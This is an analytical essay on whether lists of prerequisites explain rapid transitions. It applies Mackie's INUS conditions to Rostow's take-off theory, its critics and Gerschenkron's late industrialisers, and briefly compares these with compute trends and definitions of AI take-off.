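# Do prerequisites explain rapid technological transitions? Industrialisation and AI take-off

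## What it means for conditions to explain a transition

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution to the years between 1760 and 1830, when Britain began to replace handwork with machines on a large scale and its economy moved towards a kind of growth that no country had sustained before. Explanations often come as lists. Cartwright (2023), in *Why the Industrial Revolution Started in Britain*, names nine factors: efficient farming, cheap coal, large towns, expensive labour, overseas trade, government support for business, entrepreneurship, venture capital and new ways of selling. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, gives a more scholarly list: secure property, the rule of law, a strong but constrained state, relatively high incomes, large farms, coal and water power, and a stock of skilled workers in textiles, mining and iron.

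The corresponding list for artificial intelligence (AI) has only three entries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), progress at the frontier depends on compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), algorithms and data. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and the size of training datasets about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Our latest work* that the computing power of Broadcom's quarterly shipments of TPUs, a kind of AI chip, had doubled within three months to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

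Both lists are probably true as far as they go, but it is less clear what they explain. Everything on Crafts's list was in place by 1750, and Crafts finds no remarkable change in any of it just before the Industrial Revolution. A well-informed person in 1750 could have agreed with the whole list and still had no reason to expect cotton mills in the 1770s rather than the 1820s. The AI list is more promising in one respect, since its entries change visibly from year to year, but researchers still cannot reliably predict when a specific capability will emerge.

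### Necessary, sufficient, and needed as part of a package

A necessary condition is one without which the outcome does not occur. A sufficient condition, or set of conditions, guarantees the outcome. A fire cannot start without fuel, oxygen and a spark, so each is necessary. None is sufficient by itself, but all three together in the right place will start a fire, barring interference. A prerequisite here means a condition that people say is necessary for the transition and that has to come before it.

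Necessary conditions support inferences in one direction only. The sociologist Marion Levy used them correctly in *Some Social Obstacles to "Capital Formation" in "Underdeveloped Areas"* (1955). Levy assumed that capital formation was necessary for economic growth, "though by no means sufficient", and looked for customs and institutions that obstructed capital formation. If this assumption holds, whatever blocks capital formation also blocks growth, but a country that accumulates capital will not necessarily grow.

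Many of the things that historians call causes are neither necessary nor sufficient on their own, but each is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the example of a house fire that investigators trace to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also required inflammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler in the right spot. These three conditions together were sufficient, but the other two would not have started the fire without the short-circuit. The philosopher J. L. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

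Let P be the outcome, A the factor in question, X the rest of its package, and Y all the other packages that would have been enough. A is an INUS condition of P when "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that coal, capital and science are together enough for an industrial revolution, and that one other set of conditions, which doesn't include coal, is also enough. Coal would then be part of one sufficient set without being necessary for an industrial revolution.

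| Coal | Capital | Science | The other package | Industrial revolution | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | absent | yes | the three together are enough |
| absent | present | present | absent | no | the package needs coal |
| present | absent | absent | absent | no | coal alone is not enough |
| absent | present | present | present | yes | coal is not necessary |

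Coal is an INUS condition here, so a country that industrialised without coal would not show that coal played no part in Britain's industrialisation. AI has an example of the same structure. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, beat the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. A given amount of training compute can be a necessary part of one route to a level of performance even if another route, with better methods, needs less.

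Redundancy is harder to rule out. In Mackie's example, lightning strikes a barn full of straw at the same moment that a tramp throws a burning cigarette into it. Either would have been enough to start the fire, and people hesitate to call either one the cause. Long lists of national advantages raise the same problem. If high wages or eager investors alone would have drawn enough inventors into the textile trade, Britain did not need both. We cannot tell whether it needed both just from the fact that it had them.

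On Mackie's account, a person can have good evidence that A was an INUS condition without being able to fill in X and Y. The fire investigators need not know every way a house can burn, and a historian can have solid grounds for thinking that coal mattered in Britain without knowing exactly which other conditions it worked with. But a forecaster who infers from a set of inputs that an outcome will follow needs X to be complete, because a condition nobody thought to list may be missing.

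### Triggers and standing conditions

In Mackie's example, the fuel and the oxygen were in the house for years before it burned. They are standing conditions, meaning that they were in place long before the outcome and could be present without it. The short-circuit was the trigger, the change that completed the set of conditions sufficient for the fire.

The difference between a cause and a condition is hard to define. The natural test, a counterfactual about what would have happened had something been different, doesn't separate them, because the fire would not have happened without either the short-circuit or the oxygen. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a commentary on Mackie's later book, lists the distinction between causes and conditions among the problems for a counterfactual account.

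Mackie's 1965 article offers a better method, which is to identify which cases are being compared. Suppose a man has skin cancer. If we ask why he developed it now and not earlier, we are comparing times in his life, and a dose of radiation may be the answer. If we ask why he developed it when other men exposed to radiation did not, radiation cannot be the answer, because all of them were exposed. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the causal field. Whatever is present throughout the field cannot explain a difference within it. So a standing condition in one setting can be the trigger in another. Oxygen is usually a standing condition for fire, but it is the trigger when it leaks into a sealed chamber where sparks are constant and engineers normally keep oxygen out.

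This is why some necessary conditions explain so little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life. Both were on Earth for hundreds of millions of years before there were any people, so they don't explain when people appeared. British coal is a less extreme case. Miners had dug it for centuries, as Cartwright notes, though they dug more of it as wood grew scarce. The presence of coal doesn't explain when the Industrial Revolution began. The increase in mining might help explain the timing, if someone could show how much coal the new industries needed and when the mines could first supply it.

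The usual way to explain timing by slow-moving conditions is to find a threshold and show that the country crossed it at the right moment. Crafts checks one such threshold. The spinning jenny, a machine on which one worker could spin several threads at once, saved labour, so buying one was profitable only where labour was expensive enough. At the English price of a jenny, a wage of 3.75 pence would have been enough. English wages had reached that level by 1650, more than a century before James Hargreaves invented the machine. High wages may well have contributed to industrialisation, but a threshold crossed that early does little to explain its timing.

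Compute is a better candidate because it rises quickly and measurably. But dating a transition requires knowing the threshold as well as the trend, and the threshold for a given capability is often unknown until a model has crossed it. Sometimes the trigger is not a growing input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Making models larger had not gradually produced this improvement.

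A factor that changes just before an outcome may be a sign of it rather than a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a reason why something happened from a reason for thinking that it happened, using the example of Lambert, who attends only good seminars. His contributions may make them good, or he may just have a knack for picking them. A rise in investment shortly before a burst of growth raises the same doubt, since investors may have caused the growth or anticipated it.

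### That, when, where, how fast, and why it lasted

A theory of a transition may explain why it occurred at all, when it occurred, where, how fast it went, or why it lasted. Explaining one of these may not explain the others, as the work of the economic historian Joel Mokyr shows. Mokyr shared the 2025 economics prize for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Joel Mokyr*, 2025). *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025) lists three: science and technology that develop together, workers with the mechanical skill to put new ideas to use, and a society open to change. On this account, the three were never all present at once before the Industrial Revolution.

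Mokyr mainly explains why British growth was sustained when earlier bursts of growth were not. Renaissance Italy, seventeenth-century Sweden and the Dutch Republic in its Golden Age all grew for a time and then stopped. He argues that craftsmen could improve a technique for a while without knowing why it worked, but then ran out of improvements. Once they could learn from science why it worked, each success suggested further ones. If growth has to last before it counts as a transition, this also explains why the transition could occur at all.

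The Enlightenment does less to explain where industrialisation began. Mokyr credits it with bringing scholars and craftsmen together, but it spread across Western Europe, and many accounts put its centre in France. In Mackie's terms, it belongs to the causal field, the background shared by the cases being compared. To explain why Britain came first, Mokyr has to add something Britain had more of, and he cites its large supply of skilled artisans and engineers, along with a Parliament in which rival interests could strike bargains.

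Crafts acknowledges that Britain's early lead is much easier to explain than the date when technology began to advance faster, partly because luck may have determined the year of a key invention.

The speed of a transition needs yet another kind of explanation. By Crafts's estimates, steam power added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity between 1760 and 1800, 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. Steam would count as present on a checklist for the whole period, but over that time more of it came into use and it became cheaper to run than the early low-pressure engines, which burned a great deal of coal. Mackie notes, but does not pursue, the point that necessity and sufficiency are special cases of a more general relation, functional dependence, in which the size of one quantity depends on the size of others. Explaining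 or predicting speed requires a rule of that kind, which a list of conditions does not contain.

### Three tests for a list of conditions

Cases in which the conditions and the transition occurred together are the weakest evidence for a list of prerequisites, because many incorrect lists fit them as well as the correct one does. Britain in 1750 had coal and high wages, but it also had an established church and a taste for tea, so a list made up of those two would fit the British case equally well.

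Cases where the conditions were present but no transition followed are more informative, because they show that the conditions were not sufficient, though each may still have been necessary. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the Netherlands before the Industrial Revolution had high human capital, market-friendly institutions and some of the best technology in Europe, yet it did not industrialise first. Levy makes a similar comparison between China and Japan. To a casual observer, the two countries looked much alike when they began to develop, or China looked better placed, yet Japan succeeded and China did not. Their similarities cannot explain the different outcomes, so Levy looked for differences in social structure that the casual observer had missed.

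If the transition occurs without one of the conditions, that condition was not necessary. It may still be an INUS condition, like coal in the table.

Defenders of a list of prerequisites can revise it when a case doesn't fit. If the conditions were present and no transition followed, they can add an item. If the transition happened without coal, they can change "coal" to "cheap energy", and if that fails, to "some source of energy". People sometimes discover what really mattered this way, but a revision is suspect when nobody can measure the new item separately from the outcome. In every failed case that Mokyr examined, at least one of the three prerequisites was lacking, as the theory predicts. But it is easy to conclude that a society lacked something as broad as openness to change when one already knows that it stagnated. Crafts also objects that Mokyr offers no measure of the improvement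 in British institutions.

The tests also depend on what counts as the transition, and "take-off" has two uses. Economic take-off is the economist W. W. Rostow's term for the two or three decades in which growth becomes an economy's normal state, one stage in a longer sequence. Whether a period qualifies depends on whether growth continues afterwards, so growth in Renaissance Italy might have passed for a take-off until it stopped.

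AI take-off is the passage from AI roughly as capable as human experts to AI far beyond them. The reference page *AI Takeoff* puts the end point at a system capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen definitions, which measure speed in different ways, and traces none of them to Rostow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. His fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days, and his slow one lasts decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year. The same take-off could be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's, for example if world output doubled in four years and later in one, while the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took three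 days.

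## Rostow's take-off and the evidence on investment

Rostow turned a list of conditions into a theory with dates and numbers. In his 1956 article *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth*, he proposed that an economy and its society change so much during a take-off of two or three decades that growth afterwards is "more or less automatic". By 1959 he had made the take-off the third of five stages, and in 1960 he published a book about them, subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*, as an alternative to Marx's theory of history.

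Rostow made more specific claims than Crafts or Mokyr did. He gave an order of events, a rough duration and a level that investment had to reach, so other economists could compare his theory with the historical record.

### Five stages and a number

Rostow (1960), in *The Five Stages of Growth*, places every society in one of five categories. In the first, traditional society, output per head has a ceiling because people do not regularly apply modern science to production. In the second, the society acquires the preconditions for take-off, and the third is the take-off. In the fourth, the "drive to maturity", the economy invests 10 to 20 per cent of its income and extends modern technology to most of what it produces. In the fifth, high mass consumption, industry shifts towards making cars and household appliances.

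Rostow (1959) describes the preconditions for take-off in *The Stages of Economic Growth*, including large changes in three areas outside industry. A country has to build social overhead capital, above all transport, because without it there is no national market and the government cannot govern effectively. Farmers have to produce more, or the growing towns will go short of food. The country also has to import more, paying with exports of natural resources or with foreign loans, since it cannot yet make all the machinery it needs. Rostow adds some social and political conditions: farmers who will accept new techniques, entrepreneurs who are free to operate, and a national government able to keep order and help build the transport system. In his 1960 book, he calls an effective centralised state "almost universally, a necessary condition for take-off".

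Deaver (1970), in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*, quotes Rostow's definition of the take-off, which requires three features. Productive investment rises from 5 per cent or less of national income to over 10 per cent. At least one substantial manufacturing sector grows fast. A political and social framework exists, or quickly emerges, that exploits this expansion and keeps growth going.

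A simple model explains why a doubling of investment seemed so important. Let s be the share of income that a country saves and invests, and v the capital it needs for each unit of yearly output. If income is Y, investment is sY, which raises yearly output by sY/v, so output grows at the rate s/v. Suppose v is 3.5 and population grows by 1.4 per cent a year. If the country invests 5 per cent of its income, output grows by about 1.4 per cent a year, which only keeps pace with population. If it invests 10 per cent, output grows by about 2.9 per cent a year and income per head by about 1.5 per cent.

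But the figure of 10 per cent depends on the assumptions. If its population were constant, the country that invests 5 per cent would already have rising incomes. The economists P. T. Bauer and Charles Wilson, whose review Deaver summarises, called Rostow's figure arbitrary for this reason. They also pointed out that a country with rapid technical progress could manage with less investment.

Rostow dates the British take-off to the two decades after 1783, usually given as 1783 to 1802. He puts the French and American take-offs in the decades before 1860, the German one in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, the Japanese one in the fourth quarter, and the Russian and Canadian ones in the quarter-century before 1914. He wrote in 1960 that India and China had launched theirs in the 1950s.

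Rostow's full book, *The Stages of Economic Growth*, attributes the start of a take-off to "a particular sharp stimulus", which may be a political revolution, an invention, a jump in export prices or an inflow of foreign capital. His theory therefore has both standing conditions and a trigger, but the trigger can be almost anything, and a historian has to find it separately for each country. Rostow could explain the timing of a take-off after it had happened, but he had no rule that would have predicted it. S. G. Checkland, another critic in Deaver's survey, complained that the theory gave little systematic help with timing and no clue to the speed of the process.

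Rostow found one regularity in speed. His dates for technological maturity, such as 1850 for Britain, 1910 for Germany and 1940 for Japan, fall about sixty years after his dates for the start of take-off. He called this an oddity and admitted in 1959 that he had no argument or evidence to explain it. He wondered whether it had something to do with six decades of compound interest and three generations of people becoming used to growth. The pattern covers eight countries, and Rostow chose the dates himself.

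### Kuznets looks for the doubling

In 1960 the International Economic Association held a conference on the theory at Konstanz in Germany. The most thorough criticism came from Simon Kuznets, an economist who had done much to create the statistics of national income. Kuznets (1963), in *Notes on the Take-Off*, set five requirements for any theory of stages:

- A stage must have features that people can test against evidence and that all, or an important group, of the growing economies share.
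- The combination of features must be unique to that stage. Coming earlier or later is not enough.
- The theory must explain how the previous stage leads to this one, which takes more than calling the previous stage a preparation.
- It must also explain what brings the stage to an end and leads to the next.
- It must state which countries it covers, and allow for differences between groups of them.

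Rostow's take-off does best on the first requirement, because investment is measurable in principle. It does worse on the second, because better transport, more productive farming and new enterprises appear in his preconditions and continue through his take-off. Kuznets saw no clear line between the two stages. The rise in investment therefore had to be the main difference between them.

Kuznets estimated that net capital formation (investment minus the wear on existing buildings and equipment) in England and Wales was 4 per cent of national product in 1700–40, 5.5 per cent in 1740–70 and 6.5 per cent in 1770–1800. The last period contains most of the take-off, yet the share rose by only 1 percentage point from the period before, compared with 1.5 points between the first two. The United Kingdom did not reach 10 per cent until the 1860s.

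Even if the thirty-year average hides a sudden rise that began in 1783, that rise would have been far short of a doubling. If investment had stayed at 5.5 per cent until 1782, it would have needed to average a little over 7 per cent from 1783 to 1800 to bring the average for the whole period to 6.5 per cent.

Later research revised the British figures, but investment still did not double within Rostow's two decades. Charles Feinstein's estimates, published in 1978, showed a steeper rise in the late eighteenth century, which fitted Rostow's account better. Crafts then revised them downwards, to about 6 per cent of output in 1760, 8 per cent in 1801 and nearly 12 per cent in 1831. These are gross figures, which include the replacement of worn-out capital, so net investment was lower. On Crafts's figures, investment roughly doubled, but over about seventy years, and it passed 10 per cent well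 after 1802.

Growth rates provide another check and allow a comparison with Germany and Sweden. The economist William Easterly reports them in *Reliving the 50s* (2006), using Angus Maddison's historical estimates. The figures below show average yearly growth in income per head, in per cent. The figures for years before 1820 are very rough.

| Country | Rostow's take-off | 1700–1820 | 1820–1870 | 1870–1913 |
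|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| France | decades before 1860 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| United States | decades before 1860 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Germany | 1850–1875 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Sweden | from about 1870 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Japan | 1875–1900 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Japan fits Rostow's description well, but Germany probably does not. If German incomes had grown by only 0.1 per cent a year until 1850, they would have had to grow by about 2.6 per cent a year for the next two decades to produce the average for 1820–70. That is much faster than Germany grew after 1870, so it seems more likely that growth had picked up before the take-off began. Sweden's growth rate doubled in its take-off, but it had already reached 0.7 per cent a year in the preceding half-century, several times the earlier rate.

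Before the Konstanz conference, Everett Hagen had already suspected, in *Economic Structure and Economic Growth* (1959), that growth began and accelerated gradually wherever a settled society already existed, and that take-offs looked sudden because statistics for the earlier periods were missing. He also doubted that poor countries were unable to save, suggesting that even very poor societies spent enough on things other than necessities to finance the beginning of growth. If so, a shortage of savings had not held them back, and investment would rise once people had reasons to invest.

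According to Deaver, Kuznets thought the evidence was inconclusive because there were no figures for some of the take-off periods, but he did not think it supported Rostow's account of take-off. This caution was reasonable for most countries, but for Britain, the estimates for the late eighteenth century would have to be too low by at least a third for investment to have reached Rostow's threshold on time.

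In 1959 Rostow had already described an investment rate of 10 per cent as a result of take-off and called this definition of take-off "essentially tautological". He probably had in mind the relationship in the model above. If v stays the same, an economy cannot grow at 2.9 per cent without investing 10 per cent of its income, so high investment is part of fast growth itself. He also accepted that investment could exceed 5 per cent before take-off in countries that needed a lot of transport, such as Canada and Argentina. These concessions reconcile the theory with figures that would otherwise count against it, but the rise in investment then explains very little, because if it is a result of take-off, something else must explain why take-off began.

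### Preconditions that arrived late

Habakkuk (1961), reviewing *The Stages of Economic Growth*, argued that many of Rostow's preconditions did not come before take-off. In Deaver's summary of the review, Habakkuk pointed out that the main changes in English transport and agriculture took place during the acceleration of growth. In Russia the relevant changes in agriculture came late in the decade after take-off had started, and in China they were happening in the middle of the period Rostow assigned to take-off. Habakkuk concluded that these changes were part of the acceleration and so part of what a theory had to explain.

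Rostow's wording partly anticipates this. His 1959 article says that the economic changes required "prior or concurrent changes" in society, and that both prior and concurrent developments make industrial growth self-sustaining. This is a sound account of why growth lasted. Canals dug in the 1790s may have been among the changes needed to keep British industry growing after 1800, but they cannot explain why growth accelerated in the 1780s, unless people invested because they expected the canals. Habakkuk's objection therefore still allows transport and farming a causal role, but they no longer explain why growth started.

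Growth may also have led to some of the investment. Hagen suggested that countries had generally built their overhead capital after growth had begun and markets had expanded, and that growth and overhead capital had then reinforced each other. He offered this as a hypothesis for research and expected exceptions where difficult terrain made transport urgent.

American railways show how hard it is to tell which came first. Rostow thought they played a leading part in the American take-off because they created demand for iron, coal and machinery. Albert Fishlow, an economic historian whose review Deaver also summarises, found that the record did not match this account. When American output of pig iron first expanded rapidly, in the 1840s, rails made up an insignificant part of the demand. Locomotives burned wood, so railways needed little coal. Machine shops already served textile mills and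 steamboats before railways arrived, so American firms could soon build locomotives. Fishlow thought the railways of the 1850s mattered mainly because they opened up land for farming, although their repair shops also spread engineering skills.

Habakkuk also objected to the claim that growth after take-off sustains itself. Rostow dated Turkey's take-off to 1937, yet he conceded in a footnote to his 1960 book that it was still unclear whether Turkey had made the transition. If nobody can tell after more than twenty years, then people recognise a take-off afterwards, from the growth that followed it. The same difficulty applies to Rostow's statement that India and China had launched their take-offs in the 1950s. Both countries did keep growing. According to Easterly's figures, income per head in China rose by 2.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1975 and by 5.4 per cent between 1975 and 2001,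 while in India it rose by 1.5 and 3.0 per cent over the same periods. But Rostow could not have known this in 1960 from the preconditions alone.

Rostow's theory fits Russia less well. He judged in 1959 that Russia had reached technological maturity by about 1950, so its growth should long since have stopped depending on luck. But income per head in the Soviet Union and its successor states fell by an average of 1.1 per cent a year between 1975 and 2001. The political collapse had causes of its own, and no economic theory could be expected to foresee it, but sixty years of industrial growth had not made further growth automatic.

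Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian who argued that latecomers could find substitutes for missing prerequisites, accused Rostow of circular reasoning. The charge was that Rostow used the start of growth as proof that a country had completed the preconditions. No case could then count against the theory, because any country that had not begun to grow would be said to have incomplete preconditions.

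The remedy would be to measure the preconditions before the growth starts. Historians can do this for some of them, such as miles of canal or wheat yields per acre. But Rostow did not say how many miles or bushels were enough, and conditions such as a willingness to accept new techniques are harder to measure. The historian J. H. van Stuijvenberg tried to apply Rostow's criteria to Western Europe and found, in Deaver's account, that the preconditions stage could have begun around the time of the Crusades, in about 1600 or in the mid-1700s. Because its starting date is so uncertain, the stage is not much help in predicting when the next one should begin.

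Rostow's definition of take-off adds to the problem because it rules out failed take-offs. *Historical growth modelling*, a chapter on theories of growth, traces the idea to a 1952 book in which he defined take-off as an increase in investment and its productivity "such that a sustained increase in per capita real income results".

Rostow's choice of cases had a similar effect. Bauer and Wilson noted that his account of what happens after take-off drew only on countries that had become rich. Fishlow regretted that Rostow had not included economies, several of them in Latin America, that got well into the transition but failed to complete it. Such cases could have shown whether Rostow's list was missing something.

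### What Rostow's replies rescue

Rostow kept answering his critics until at least 1990. One of them, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, had called the theory teleological, meaning that it presented history as inevitable progress towards a goal that nobody had set. Rostow responded in *The Critics and the Evidence*, an appendix to his book, but his 1959 article already contains a good answer. In it he describes the stages as a series of choices that societies make, for example between modernising the economy and fighting their neighbours, and he expects take-off to be postponed where leaders choose to fight. Take-off is therefore not inevitable in his theory, and a country with the economic preconditions can wait a long time for it, depending on politics.

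Rostow's more important reply to Kuznets was that growth starts in a few leading sectors, such as cotton textiles in Britain, where people first apply modern techniques. If a sector makes up 2 per cent of an economy and grows by 10 per cent a year while the rest does not grow, it at first adds only 0.2 percentage points to national growth. After twenty years it makes up about 12 per cent of the economy and adds 1.2 points. The beginning of the process is therefore easy to miss in the national totals that Kuznets studied, just as steam power barely shows up in national productivity figures before 1830.

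This reply is correct, and it saves much of the theory. Fishlow, who severely criticised Rostow's totals, thought the idea of leading sectors offered insights into how growth spreads from one industry to others. But if the leading sectors are too small to move national output during the take-off, they are unlikely to double national investment in the same two decades, and Rostow's definition requires both the fast-growing sector and the doubling. In Britain, cotton was growing very fast in the 1780s, when investment was nowhere near 10 per cent. Fishlow complained that Rostow moved between these two accounts of take-off without ever joining them.

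In *Reflections on the Debate as of 1990*, Rostow argued that Kuznets had moved closer to his own view. At Konstanz, Kuznets had denied that a clear boundary separated the preconditions from the take-off, found the data too weak to show a substantial rise in investment, and insisted on studying growth through national totals. Rostow reports that Kuznets modified all three positions in a 1971 book. In that book, Kuznets judged the break between premodern and modern growth sharp enough to date, and his dates for eight countries agreed well with Rostow's take-offs.

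This is Rostow's account of his opponent's change of mind, but the agreement on dates does support him, because it counts against the view that growth crept up so slowly that any starting date would be arbitrary. Rostow had claimed much more, however, than a beginning that historians can date. People can agree on the decade in which a country's growth began and still disagree about what caused it, whether the change took twenty years or eighty, and whether the preconditions were complete. Kuznets also found his dates by looking back over a century or more of growth, so they do not answer Habakkuk's objection that nobody can recognise a take-off while it is happening.

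### Take-offs since 1950

Easterly returned to the question because international organisations had revived the idea that poor countries were stuck in poverty and that a large, aid-financed increase in investment would make them take off. He looked for sudden and lasting take-offs in the data. To qualify, a country's income per head had to grow by between −0.5 and 0.5 per cent a year in one period, and by more than 1.5 per cent a year in every period afterwards.

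Among today's rich countries, only Japan met the rule. Britain failed because its growth after 1820, though lasting, did not average more than 1.5 per cent until after 1960. A rule that excludes the first industrial nation is too strict to settle whether take-offs happen in general, and periods of about fifty years are too long to locate a take-off that lasts twenty. The rule is better suited to poor countries after 1950, which could copy existing technology and were expected by aid agencies to grow much faster than Britain ever had.

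Easterly had figures going back to 1913 or earlier for 44 developing countries. Five passed the test: Hong Kong, India, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. He then tried a variant that allowed growth of up to 1 per cent before the take-off but required more than 2 per cent after it. China, Indonesia, Taiwan and Vietnam now qualified, but Hong Kong, India and Singapore dropped out because their growth had accelerated in steps. Most of the other countries failed because their growth did not last. Latin America as a whole grew by 1.8 per cent a year between 1870 and 1913 and by 2.5 per cent between 1950 and 1975, but by only 0.8 per cent after that.

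He also used a statistical method that dates changes in a country's growth rate, so that he did not have to choose the periods himself. Among 139 countries, he found one take-off, in Costa Rica in 1945. When he counted growth statistically indistinguishable from zero as stagnation and growth significantly above zero as success, he also found take-offs in Bolivia, Brazil and Cape Verde. The Asian successes were missing, in some cases because their yearly figures did not go back far enough. The list of countries therefore depends heavily on the method, but lasting take-offs from stagnation are rare under every method he used.

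Of these data, the investment figures come closest to testing Rostow's mechanism. Between 1950 and 1975, investment averaged 43 per cent of output in Singapore and 31 per cent in Hong Kong, among the highest rates in the world. But it averaged 19 per cent in South Korea, 14 per cent in Taiwan, 13 per cent in China, 11 per cent in India and 9 per cent in Indonesia. Taiwan, China, India and Indonesia were in the lower half of the world ranking. Across the whole sample, a country's investment rate did not significantly predict whether it would take off.

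Rostow could object that his theory concerns a rise in investment, and Easterly had no figures from before 1950 that would show one. India and Indonesia may have doubled their investment from a very low base. Even so, most countries invested a larger share of their output than these two, and hardly any of them took off. Governments in 22 African countries spent $342 billion on public investment between 1970 and 1994, and income per head there did not grow.

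## Late industrialisers that lacked the prerequisites

Rostow expected countries to acquire much the same preconditions before they took off, but Gerschenkron thought that several large European economies had industrialised without them. Marx had remarked that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962, first published in 1952) calls this a half-truth. He agreed that Germany had broadly followed England, but argued that backward countries tended to industrialise at a different speed and in a different way because they were backward. He developed the argument in *Reflections on the Concept of “Prerequisites” of Modern Industrialization* (1957, reprinted in 1994), where he considered whether industrialisation needs any particular conditions to be in place first.

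Gerschenkron wanted to explain what he called the "great spurt", a sudden and lasting rise in the growth rate of industrial output, for example from 1 or 2 per cent a year to 5 or 6. Unlike Rostow's take-off, the great spurt covers only manufacturing and mining, so a country can have one while its national income is still growing slowly.

In Gerschenkron's sense, a country is backward if it lacks some of the conditions that helped another country industrialise before it. St John (2021), in *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness*, lists the conditions that people might credit for Britain's industrialisation, including capital to invest, people willing to work for wages, entrepreneurs, commercial honesty and productive farms. The more of these a country lacked, the more backward it was. Gerschenkron's ranking for the mid-nineteenth century, from least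 to most backward, was France, Germany, Austria, Italy and Russia.

Backwardness also had an advantage, because a late starter could borrow machines and methods that others had spent decades developing, so the longer it waited, the more it stood to gain. Gerschenkron described a tension between such a country's actual and potential output that grew until the expected gains were large enough to overcome the obstacles. The country then had to find institutions or policies to substitute for the prerequisites it lacked.

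This account does not explain well when a spurt begins. Gerschenkron gave no way to measure the tension, and St John objects that the spurt seems to start whenever governments or bankers decide to make the effort. Gerschenkron was more specific about how the substitutes worked.

### Banks in Germany, the state in Russia

British factory owners could often start small and reinvest their profits. German firms in the 1850s needed more money at the outset, because the most advanced technology they could borrow was in blast furnaces and engineering, which required large plants. Capital was scarce and scattered, and many people distrusted industry, so the missing prerequisite was private capital that its owners would invest in factories.

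Investment banks were the substitute. *Summaries of Lectures in ECO 303Y1*, notes for a University of Toronto course, explains how they worked. A bank first attracted the savings of wealthy landowners, who deposited money or invested in the bank itself. It then made short- and long-term loans to industrial firms and underwrote their share issues, guaranteeing to buy any shares that other investors did not. None of these banks failed, and they generally paid 6 to 8 per cent, so people who might never have bought shares in an ironworks trusted a bank with their money. The banks also helped manage the firms, which was useful where experienced entrepreneurs were scarce. As the firms grew, they could pay for more of their investment themselves and needed the banks less.

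It is harder to say how much of the German spurt the banks caused. Four of the eight great investment banks, including Deutsche Bank, opened in 1870 or later, some twenty years after the spurt began. These four did not start the spurt, though they may have helped to keep German industry growing.

Russia in 1890 was missing more of the prerequisites for industrialisation than Germany had been. Private capital was scarcer, commercial banks were developing slowly, and most peasants were too poor to buy many factory goods.

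The Russian state supplied much of the capital. *Financing Late Industrialization* (Suesse and Grigoriadis, 2025) describes how Sergei Witte, finance minister from 1892 to 1903, changed the role of the State Bank. Before Witte, the bank had mainly collected taxes and deposits in the provinces and sent the money to St Petersburg. In 1894 he gave it a new charter that let it lend freely to industry. It offered longer loans than most commercial banks, and in 1897 it charged about 1 percentage point less interest. The state raised the money through taxes, which fell heavily on the poor, and by selling bonds abroad.

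The state also supplied some of the demand. It ordered goods from factories and built railways, including the Trans-Siberian, so steelworks had a buyer before peasants could afford their products. Tariffs protected the steelworks from Western competitors. In effect, the government taxed consumers and spent part of the revenue on the output of heavy industry.

Russian industrial output grew by 8 to 9 per cent a year between 1890 and 1900, faster than Germany's or Japan's at the time. St John gives about 6 per cent for Germany's spurt and 2 to 3 per cent for British industry during the Industrial Revolution. Output doubles in 28 years at 2.5 per cent a year, in 12 years at 6 per cent and in 9 years at 8 per cent.

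A boom under an active government does not prove that the government caused it. Suesse and Grigoriadis cite two economic historians, Paul Gregory and Arcadius Kahan, who argued that Russia may have grown despite the state's interventions. To test the effect of Witte's credit, Suesse and Grigoriadis matched 2,677 factories in the 1908 manufacturing census with their entries in a census from the early 1890s. They measured each factory's access to credit by its distance from the provincial capital, where the State Bank normally had its branch. Distance mattered because branch managers tended to lend to people in local networks. They then compared provinces that had a branch by 1908 with provinces that did not. In the earlier census, distance from the capital was no greater a handicap in the first group than in the second. By 1908 it was a greater handicap in the first group, where each extra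 10 kilometres was associated with a further loss of about 3 per cent of revenue.

The effect was stronger where commercial banks were few and markets were small. This supports Gerschenkron's argument in particular, because a substitute should matter most where the thing it replaces is missing. But the study compares factories with one another, and some may have grown at the expense of competitors farther from a bank. Suesse and Grigoriadis also could not observe what else the taxpayers' money might have achieved. Their result shows that state credit helped the factories that could get it, but Gregory's doubt about the economy as a whole may still be justified.

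Witte's successors cut industrial lending. When rapid growth returned after 1907, commercial banks provided more of the finance, and *Banking System, Tsarist* counts more than a thousand private and joint-stock banks in Russia by 1913. Gerschenkron thought Russia was becoming more like Germany. Industrialisation had produced some of the conditions that Russia lacked at the start.

### Predictions about speed, scale and finance

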